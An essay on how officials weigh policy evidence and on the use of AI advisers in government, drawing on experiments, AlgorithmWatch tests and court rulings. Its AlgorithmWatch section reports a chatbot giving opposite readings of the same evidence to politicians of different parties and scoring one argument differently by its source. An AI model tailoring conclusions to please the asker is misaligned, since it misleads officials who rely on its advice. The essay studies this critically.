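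The evidence may not have been what persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some may have just learned that such letters exist, and that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. The session was also much longer than the minister's ten minutes. When the researchers later emailed a link to the written brief to invited mayors who hadn't come, few clicked on it.

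### How far officials moved

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, almost half of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own town. Each official then had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could offer some of them for the result of a real study. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth about $36, so they wanted the information.

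After seeing one study, the officials gave it an average weight of about 0.37, in the same range as the weights that volunteers gave to advice. The average hides large differences between people:

| What officials did after seeing a result | Share |
|---|---|
| Didn't change their estimate | 28% |
| Moved part of the way towards the result | 43% |
| Moved past it | 13% |
| Moved away from it | 15% |

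Some of the odder responses may come from rounding, because the officials could only answer in steps of 0.1 standard deviations.

The officials trusted larger studies more, but by less than the difference in sample size. Relative to their own first estimates, they gave an American study with a sample of 4,667 about five times as much weight as a Michigan study with a sample of 123, whereas weighting by sample size alone would have given it 38 times as much. Hjort and colleagues compare this with a well-known tendency to neglect sample size, but the officials' caution may have been partly reasonable. A large American study gives a precise estimate for America, but a Brazilian mayor's main doubt is whether the programme would work the same way in Brazil.

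### Good news and wide margins

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville removed that doubt by telling people to treat the new results as repeats of a study of the same programme. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

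Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw invented results, and then assigned probabilities again. The researchers randomly chose whether the results included a figure 2 points above or 2 points below the person's own estimate, and also varied the margin of error. This design measures how beliefs change, but it can't measure accuracy because the results were invented.

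People gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. When Vivalt and Coville included only people whose updated estimates fell between their first estimate and the new result, the difference shrank to about 0.08 and could have been chance. The evidence that people paid too little attention to the margin of error is weaker still, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of the three main tests.

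Small errors like these can add up. Vivalt and Coville calculated what a typical participant would believe after seeing six studies of a programme that gives families cash. The participant would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, while an ideal reasoner would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

The government officials initially expected more from the programmes than the researchers did and were more confident in their expectations, although they said they knew less about the programmes. A minister who is already certain that free buses work may likewise expect more from them than researchers do, while knowing less about them.

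The Brazilian experiment did not find that officials gave extra weight to good news, but its result is compatible with Vivalt and Coville's. Its estimate of 0.02 has a margin of error from about −0.11 to 0.15, and theirs runs from about 0.05 to 0.29, so a modest preference for good news, of perhaps 0.1, would fit both. Officials can also take in bad news. Briscese and List report in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a widely used programme changed their views when a large experiment showed that it didn't work.

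Officials and researchers also took uncertainty into account when allocating money. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide a small real fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out. Seeing results with wide margins of error lowered the share they gave to cash transfers by 8 percentage points and raised the share for research by about 6. This was a sensible response, but Vivalt and Coville estimate that it would have been larger if participants had fully understood how wide the margins were.

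One remedy may be to give the study's sample size. In a follow-up, 877 online volunteers judged the value of a result better when they saw its sample size than when they saw an equivalent confidence interval. An AI forecast about the congestion charge has no sample size, but the adviser could say how many similar cities the forecast relied on.

### What officials look for

Local officials in the United States seem to pay far more attention to the size of an effect than to how it was measured. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 of these officials to compare pairs of invented programmes, each with a table of 15 facts such as the cost, the result and the type of study. The officials said which programme, if either, they would recommend.

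Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme when the research reported a large effect than when it reported none. They were only 2 points more likely to recommend it when the evidence came from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group, a difference that could be chance. The size of the effect influenced their recommendations just as much when the evidence was weak. They even rated the research as more trustworthy when it reported a large effect, although nothing else about it had changed.

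This makes exaggerated summaries more dangerous. A minister who reads that free buses had a huge effect elsewhere may assume the study was good.

The way effects were presented also influenced recommendations. If free buses raised the share of commuters who take the bus from 20% to 25%, an adviser could truthfully call that a rise of 5 percentage points or a rise of 25%. In the experiment, programmes with large effects were over 10 percentage points more likely to be recommended when the table used percentage changes, like the 25% in this example.

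Only 0.7% of the officials Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and just 2.5% of those held elected office. The experiment measured recommendations about imaginary programmes, so it can't show whether officials would make worse decisions in practice. Favourable politics also added about 9 points, which could be good judgment, because a programme can't help anyone if the council blocks it.

### Two aids for judging size

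Officials may care about the size of an effect and still struggle to use it when making a decision. For *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 191 US federal employees, many of them senior, what was the most their department should pay for various hypothetical programmes. Each description included how many people the programme would reach, what it would achieve and how long the effects would last.

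To work out a programme's impact, you have to combine these facts. Say a city emails a million commuters about free bus passes, and the email gets 10% of them to click on a link. One in 100 of those who click stops driving to work, for one year. The impact is

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years without driving to work

Few people would do this sum in their heads while reading a briefing, and "a million commuters" sounds impressive without it.

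Toma and Bell tested two aids, neither of which added new facts about a programme. The impact calculator showed each possible price with the yearly cost per person helped beside it, so a price of $3 million for the bus passes would appear with "$3,000". The side-by-side page showed a strong and a weaker version of the same programme together, so that people could see what a high or low number looked like.

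The researchers summarised the results with an elasticity, *e*. If one programme has *r* times the impact of another, people value it about *r*^*e* times as much. An elasticity of 1 means the value people assign rises in proportion to impact, and 0 means impact makes no difference. The last column for each group is calculated from the elasticities.

| Aid | Officials' elasticity | Officials' value for 1,000 times the impact | Public's elasticity | Public's value for 1,000 times the impact |
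|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 10 times as much | 0.21 | 4 times |
| Impact calculator | 0.53 | 38 times | 0.38 | 14 times |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 60 times | 0.46 | 25 times |
| Both | not tested | not tested | 0.60 | 65 times |

Without help, officials would pay only about ten times as much for a programme that did a thousand times as much good. Both aids worked mainly by lowering what people would pay for weak programmes.

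An invented programme has no correct price, so the experiment did not measure whether officials' valuations were accurate or whether they acted on them. An official might reasonably value launching a programme for reasons that have little to do with how many people it helps. But if the officials had only been stating their considered preferences, doing a calculation for them shouldn't have changed their answers so much. Toma and Bell conclude that the difficulty of the task was part of the problem.

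These aids are probably the closest thing to a good AI briefing that anyone has tested on officials. An AI adviser could produce both in seconds for the congestion charge and the free buses, giving the cost of each car journey avoided and showing the two policies side by side. But the adviser would have to choose which benefit to count, and the minister should know about that choice, because the charge might look better on cost per journey avoided and the buses on cost per poor household helped.

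On the side-by-side page, people easily spotted the best programme, which was always one of the two shown, but were less able to tell the three weaker versions apart. A minister shown a good option beside a bad one may learn which is better but not whether either is worth the money.

Officials who had already used an aid were no more sensitive to impact when they went back to judging programmes without one. They will probably need an aid each time they judge a programme.

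### Trials with AI

Several newer trials that gave AI tools to people in government measured speed, output or preferences instead of judgment. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a randomised trial with 1,559 judges, about half of those in Pakistan's trial courts. The main result is the number of cases cleared, which matters in a country with over two million cases waiting but doesn't show that the judges decided cases better.

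*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) comes closer, because human evaluators scored the quality of people's answers. On a task about understanding documents, people with AI scored 17% higher and worked 34% faster than people without it. On a data analysis task, they scored 12% lower. AI could therefore help a minister's staff understand a long report on congestion charges but make their analysis of the traffic figures worse.

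Courts have more experience than most of government with short machine advice. Before deciding on release or a sentence, some judges see a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research, found that such aids have had at most modest effects on these decisions. A small effect on what judges did could mean that they ignored good advice, rightly ignored bad advice, or already agreed with it.

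More results are coming. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, a trial that gives officials in Sri Lanka an AI system for finding evidence, is due to end in January 2028. Its main outcomes are attitudes, use of the system and what officials say about their own practice, so even a clear success wouldn't show that they judged policies more accurately. *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* tests whether policymakers prefer summaries written by experts, by AI or by AI with expert support. Their preferences won't show which summaries improve their judgment, because people often like advice that doesn't help them.

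Trials like these could test accuracy too if they had officials forecast the results of unpublished policy experiments.

### Do results from volunteers apply to officials?

Toma and Bell ran their experiment on 500 members of the American public as well as on officials. The officials responded somewhat more to impact, with an elasticity of 0.33 compared with 0.21 for the public. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* calls the public "markedly less sensitive", but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.147). The aids helped both groups almost equally, raising elasticity by an average of 0.20 among officials and 0.21 among the public. Someone who had tested the aids only on the public would therefore have correctly predicted that they would help officials.

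Vivalt and Coville also compared their participants with online volunteers and found no significant differences in how the two groups treated good news or margins of error. This is weak evidence that the groups are alike, because the sample included only about 84 government officials. The volunteers gave good news 0.12 more weight than bad news. For officials, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from well below zero to about three times the volunteers' figure.

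Knowing the subject seems to matter more than holding office. In Toma and Bell's experiment, officials who judged programmes from their own policy area were more sensitive to impact than those who judged unfamiliar ones. General experience with evaluations made no clear difference. An experienced transport official may therefore use a traffic briefing better than a volunteer, but a minister who has just moved from the health department may not.

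The officials in these studies were probably also more open to evidence than most. Vivalt and Coville found many of theirs at workshops on evaluating policies. Toma and Bell recruited many through the people in charge of evidence at each agency, but only 13% of those they invited finished the survey.

Volunteers are probably a good guide to which kind of page helps people and a rough guide to how much it will change their minds. To save its officials' time, a department could test several layouts for its AI briefings on members of the public. Volunteers can't show whether a briefing will change policy, because they don't make policy. The Brazilian mayors did make policy, but nobody had asked them to give up something they had promised voters.

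## AI advisers in government

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, says he often spends an hour or two a day with a chatbot to organise his thoughts. He gives it rough ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the reply and repeats the process, usually four or five times. But when the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts he had written as minister, the ministry replied that he hadn't used AI chatbots in that role. In AlgorithmWatch's account of the exchange, *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, Marsh (2026) finds it hard to see how the minister's thinking could fall outside his job.

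Outsiders know far more about which AI tools governments have than about what officials ask them. In summer 2025, Britain's in-house chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. Marsh reports that the Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice has a deal to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT. Swiss officials have GovGPT, which runs on a model from Meta, and Hamburg and Baden-Württemberg have their own tools. All of these can research a subject and summarise documents.

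The American military began using Claude in its operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Official attitudes are still changing. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI (Koopman, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, 2026). A month later the government admitted that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, but said that nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026).

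The best public evidence of what ministers ask AI is a list of seven prompts by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which *New Scientist* obtained. In one, he asked which podcasts he should appear on. In another, he asked why small and medium businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI. That question assumes they were slow, and an agreeable adviser will explain why without checking whether that is true. The government has rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

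### The tariff formula

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on goods from most of the world, and observers soon worked out a formula that reproduced the numbers. It divided America's trade deficit with a country by America's imports from that country, then halved the result. A poor country that sold America $100 million of clothes and bought $10 million of American goods would face a tariff of 45%. When people asked chatbots how to fix trade deficits, several gave much the same formula, with warnings that it was very simplistic and risky.

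The tariffs' fit with the formula and chatbots' tendency to suggest it are both well documented. The claim that officials got the formula from a chatbot is only an inference, which Marsh calls "admittedly unprovable". The match is weak evidence because the formula is so simple that an official in a hurry could have come up with it without one, and a chatbot might suggest it for the same reason. The officials' prompts could settle the question, but nobody has published any.

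If officials did use a chatbot, they kept its formula and ignored its warnings.

### Testing the prompts that officials might write

AlgorithmWatch wrote its own prompts because real ones are scarce. Official training often recommends telling the chatbot who a briefing is for, so the researchers varied such details and compared the answers.

In one test, a policy analyst needed replies to emails from the offices of two German politicians, Saskia Esken of the centre-left and Friedrich Merz of the centre-right. Both emails asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported, and asked that the answer acknowledge uncertainty. The reply to Esken said the evidence better supported strong regulation, while the reply to Merz said it better supported caution about regulation. Both replies expressed medium confidence.

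Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But Esken's email expressed concern about big companies and Merz's about the cost of compliance, so the model may have been responding to the opinions rather than the names. The difference matters for a minister's staff because they can leave the minister's opinion out of a question, but a model given the minister's name and party may still infer it.

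In another test, researchers asked the model to rate, from 0 to 1, the strength of an argument for keeping nuclear power. The model gave it 0.78 when it was attributed to a research institute at a Swiss university and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Marsh points out that many people would find an argument more convincing if it came from someone who usually takes the other side. There is some justification for the lower score, since a statement that an organisation would be very unlikely to make may be fake, but the researchers had asked about the argument's strength, and the argument was the same both times.

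An official who checked the facts in these answers might have found no errors. However, the tests were small, and similar changes sometimes made no difference, so the results show only that this can happen. The much larger study by Pradhan and colleagues is better evidence of how often it does.

### Shulman's case for trusted advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, expects AI advisers well beyond today's systems to improve government enormously. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that leaders often undermine their own aims because they don't understand the technical details or the people below them want something else. An AI adviser they trusted could show them where this was happening.

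His main example is Covid-19, which caused more than $10 trillion in damage. Experts already knew that a pandemic was likely at some point and that coronaviruses were a major risk, so he thinks it would have been worth spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention. When the first patients arrived in Wuhan, local officials may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. An AI adviser could have told China's leaders how badly an uncontrolled outbreak would damage the party. Local officials could have reported the truth and pointed to their own AI's advice if anyone blamed them for causing a panic.

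In the United States, the public health agency was slow to produce a working Covid test and kept others from using theirs. An AI adviser could have explained to President Donald Trump how this was hurting his chances of re-election. Trump also wanted a vaccine before the election. Shulman's adviser would have told him that the timetable was too slow and recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to learn quickly whether the vaccine works. It would also have pointed out each delay, such as when a committee went home for the weekend and decided three days later than it could have.

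None of this requires leaders to want anything new. Trump already wanted the vaccine, and the Brazilian mayors already wanted the tax revenue before anyone briefed them on reminder letters. This is the strongest part of Shulman's case, because it is much easier to persuade leaders to take advice that serves an aim they already have.

The example also benefits from hindsight. An adviser that would have warned about the outbreak in January 2020 would have warned about others too, and most of those would have faded away. Suppose a worrying outbreak has a 5% chance of becoming a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, for an expected loss of $500 billion. A $10 billion response that cut the risk by only a tenth would save $50 billion on average. But 19 times in 20 there would have been no pandemic even without the response, and the leader would seem to have wasted $10 billion.

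Shulman proposes making the advice public. If everyone knows that an honest AI recommended the spending, a leader who follows the advice has some protection from blame if the outbreak fades, and one who ignores the advice looks much worse if the outbreak continues. That would help with the problem Axelrod and Page describe, that honest advisers rarely get credit for their warnings.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that some social questions may be unanswerable however clever the adviser is. Shulman replies that some people already answer them better than others, so there must be something to know. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show how much better anyone could get at answering them. His example relies on forecasts of the effects of particular decisions, and no AI has a long public record of getting those right for governments.

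Wiblin also points out that politics is competitive, so an opposition party that would gain from a slow vaccine could ask its own AI adviser how to delay one. Shulman thinks voters would punish this if they could see who was to blame, and that even 5% of voters using honest AI advice could swing elections. He may be right, but then the benefit depends on both voters and leaders trusting AI advisers.

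### Would a leader listen?

Astral Codex Ten is more pessimistic. It argues that many policies survive even though no expert who has thought honestly about them supports them, so it isn't obvious why one more expert would change anything. Smart people with AI on their phones still post false claims that it would have corrected if asked.

A president also has good reason to be wary of dissent. Some people around a president want to block the president's policies to help another faction, and an honest warning can sound just like an attempt at sabotage.

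Say a president thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad. Honest aides object to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. If all aides are honest, an objection raises the chance that the plan is bad from 50% to 80%. But if two aides in five are saboteurs who object to everything, and the president can't tell who they are, an objection raises it only to

(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 63%

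A rational president would therefore learn much less from the same honest warning. Real presidents may discount it even more, because they reached office by winning many times and may remember the people who said they would lose.

An AI model has no faction of its own, so a president might take its objections more seriously than a human adviser's. That advantage disappears if the president distrusts the company that made the model. Strict honesty could also make an AI adviser awkward, because politicians often expect their staff to defend the official story in public.

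Despite its doubts, Astral Codex Ten suggests that trust in AI forecasters could build slowly. Experts made some very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and people came to trust expertise less. If AI forecasters make some very good calls over the next decade, people may get used to relying on them. This seems plausible for forecasts that the public can see and check. A good record is less likely to build trust in private advice on one-off decisions, where nobody learns what would have happened under the other option. The blogger also rejected the AI forecasts about a US-China treaty, which suggests that a good record isn't always enough.

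### Rules for an adviser

Companies could address some of these problems in the rules they write for their models. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text for such rules. Under this draft, when a decision is unusually important, the AI should ask whether the person is considering enough options, has enough information and ought to be deciding alone. It should raise ethical considerations the person has missed, openly and as a separate point. It should also say plainly when it disagrees, but still help unless the request is harmful.

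The draft took a couple of days' work, and Forethought calls the conclusions very tentative. The writer invented four situations, wrote an ideal answer to each, and compared those answers with ones from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

In the situation closest to government, a senator's aide asks which two or three of about a dozen health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular at home. The ideal answer recommends a few, then separately notes that a pandemic preparedness bill does badly on both criteria but could matter enormously. A couple of the models mentioned that bill's benefits, but only in passing.

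The models did worse when the head of an AI company asked whether to pause development after worrying test results. They mostly analysed the company's strategy in great detail. They rarely challenged how the company was making the decision or pointed out biases that might distort it. The ideal answer does both and suggests other options, such as a 90-day pause. One person wrote the questions, the ideal answers and the verdicts, so the exercise mainly shows that current models don't behave as that person would like.

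Experiments on advice give the most support to the draft's rule that the AI should often ask questions before it advises. In the Oxford experiment, people left out symptoms that the chatbots needed to know. In the trial with Fitbit users, an AI that began by interviewing people produced more accurate lists of diagnoses.

Debate covers only the options it starts with. Questioning those options would fix this weakness, but nobody seems to have tested whether doing so leads to better decisions.

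Models were found to usually criticise a user's position without mentioning a view of their own, so raising considerations openly is a sensible response. Disclosure lets the user discount the advice, but the advice is still based on someone else's values. In another of the situations, an executive has to divide computing power between teams. The ideal answer leans towards giving more to the team working on AI safety, with an acknowledgement that this partly reflects a view about what is good for society.

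The rule about disagreeing plainly is meant to counter sycophancy, but the draft partly undermines that rule. It also tells the AI to hold back a point that the user might find preachy, and suggests asking whether the user would thank it for questioning the decision, "either now or in hindsight". A minister who has promised free buses in three speeches probably won't thank anyone for questioning the promise. Hindsight isn't a much better test, because an unlikely disaster usually doesn't happen, and a sound warning about it then looks mistaken.

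The draft also has no rules about probabilities, worst cases or the size of an effect, although vague or missing numbers caused many of the problems in the experiments.

### The four-page brief

In a recent competition for AI policy advice, the organisers supplied forecasts for five scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and the effect of AI on jobs. They also supplied a four-page template like those that officials use to advise political leaders. Entrants wrote 29 briefs, each with options and a recommendation for a particular leader. They wrote for someone with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

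The briefing format is based on the idea that policy advice consists of two predictions, one about what will probably happen and one about how much a given action would change it. Reports rarely state either prediction explicitly. A brief on a congestion charge would give the chance of worse traffic with the charge and without it.

If both predictions were stated, readers wouldn't have to guess what a phrase like "a serious possibility" meant, and they would be less likely to confuse what a decision causes with what tends to accompany it. But to fill in the template's second prediction, someone still has to estimate what the charge would do, and a bad estimate looks as authoritative in a neat table as a good one.

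Judges with government experience graded the entries. Their grades are good evidence of whether officials would take a brief seriously, but not of whether readers would judge the options more accurately. Spohn and colleagues found that officials trust research more when it reports a large effect, so exaggeration in a brief could also impress experienced readers.

The two designs would work well together, with the AI asking its questions before anyone writes the four pages.

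### Who controls the adviser

A company that writes rules for its model also decides what kind of adviser a government gets. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives the example of officials asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI. If it recommends rules that would suit OpenAI, the officials can't easily tell whether the advice is honest.

Shulman expects powerful leaders to rely on AIs that their allies have built or at least checked. That would reduce the AI company's influence, but it would also put the people with the most reason to flatter the leader in charge of the adviser. He sees a version of this danger in a ruling party that uses AI to make officials as loyal as possible, because its future leaders may come to believe their own propaganda.

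In 2026, an American court treated a company's influence over its model as a security risk. Anthropic's contracts banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the bans relaxed, and Anthropic refused. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth excluded Claude from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law.

A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld this by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority opinion relies heavily on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract ruled out using Claude in an operation already under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would work as needed.

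The law covers the risk that someone might "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued this meant hostile acts, such as spying by foreign states. The majority held that motive was irrelevant and that what Anthropic did was enough. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant subversive acts carried out by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a company becomes a risk just by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department considers unreasonable.

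CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sides with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On the other side, Thayer, who had filed a brief for the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that an essential supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

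The courts haven't settled the matter. In August a federal judge in California found that a similar designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation. That ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim" in its opening. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

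The case concerned tasks that Claude might refuse to do. Refusal is one of the less dangerous ways an adviser can fail a minister, because the minister knows that no answer has come and can ask someone else. If a company's training shifted every estimate a few points towards the company's own view, the minister would probably never notice. The Pentagon could also read Anthropic's restrictions in its contract, but the opinions that Pradhan and colleagues measured appeared only when they compared many answers.

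Giving the government full control wouldn't remove the problem either. A government that can make a supplier remove restrictions may also be able to make it remove unwelcome opinions. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which governments impose their own biases, so that different countries' AIs make different forecasts about the same event. The blogger proposes trusting whichever AI wins the most money from the others on prediction markets. That could work for elections and wars, but a market can't easily settle what effects a congestion charge would have.

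### One model, many offices

Even an honest adviser can cause trouble if the whole government uses it. Suppose five departments estimate how much the charge would cut traffic, and each estimate is typically out by 10 points. If their mistakes are unrelated, the average of the five is typically out by only about 4.5 points. But if they all ask the same model, their mistakes will be similar. When the mistakes of any two departments have a correlation *ρ*, *n* estimates are worth only

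*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With five departments and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. The average is then out by about 9 points, hardly better than a single estimate.

Marsh argues that when officials put similar questions to similar chatbots, their agreement can look like a consensus. A cabinet that saw five departments agree for this reason would feel more confident than it should. Nobody can detect this by reviewing one answer at a time, so someone has to compare answers across departments.

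Using models from several companies should help, though probably less than it seems, because the companies train on much of the same text. It may also be hard to do. In *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain's public sector depends on a few large technology suppliers. The committee described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with this and treated dependence on foreign suppliers as a weakness that adversaries could exploit.

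A department that has learned to correct for one model's slant would often have to start again after switching suppliers, because models differ a lot in how far they follow the user's opinion or their own. Britain moved from Redbox to commercial chatbots within months. Any staff who had spent the summer writing down their estimates and learning how far to trust Redbox would have had to do it again.

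### Who answers for the decision

The minister who makes the decision remains accountable for it. A model can't resign, answer questions in parliament or lose an election. Swiss guidance requires officials to be able to justify, at any time, a decision they based on an AI's output. Britain's AI Playbook calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages", and German federal guidelines call for human oversight. The American military insists that humans make the final decisions when it uses AI, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

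These principles are easy to satisfy on paper. As Marsh points out, an official who skims an answer and approves it has technically kept a human in the loop. A minister who sees a briefing labelled as partly written by AI doesn't learn from the label what to do about it. The problem gets worse as advice moves up the hierarchy. If a junior official asks a chatbot to compare the charge with free buses, a senior official shortens the answer and the minister picks an option, nobody may have considered why the answer favoured commuters over bus passengers. The minister is still accountable for that choice, despite not knowing about it.

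Part of Shulman's case also conflicts with accountability. He wants politicians to be able to cite the AI's advice because this would protect them when they make a brave decision, but it could also protect a minister who made a careless one. "The AI recommended it" should be no better an excuse than "my officials recommended it", and arguably a worse one, since the minister's own staff chose the model and wrote the question.

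A written record would make the minister's responsibility easier to enforce. It could include the exact question, the model's name and version, the full answer, what staff cut from it and why the minister accepted or rejected the advice. AlgorithmWatch is working on similar principles that would require officials to show how they had challenged or accepted the AI's choices. The record would also let the department score the model's forecasts later.

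Ministers who expect to see their questions in a newspaper may stop asking awkward ones, or ask them on a private phone. The department could reduce this risk by keeping the record confidential until a year after the decision, then releasing it unless there was a security reason not to.
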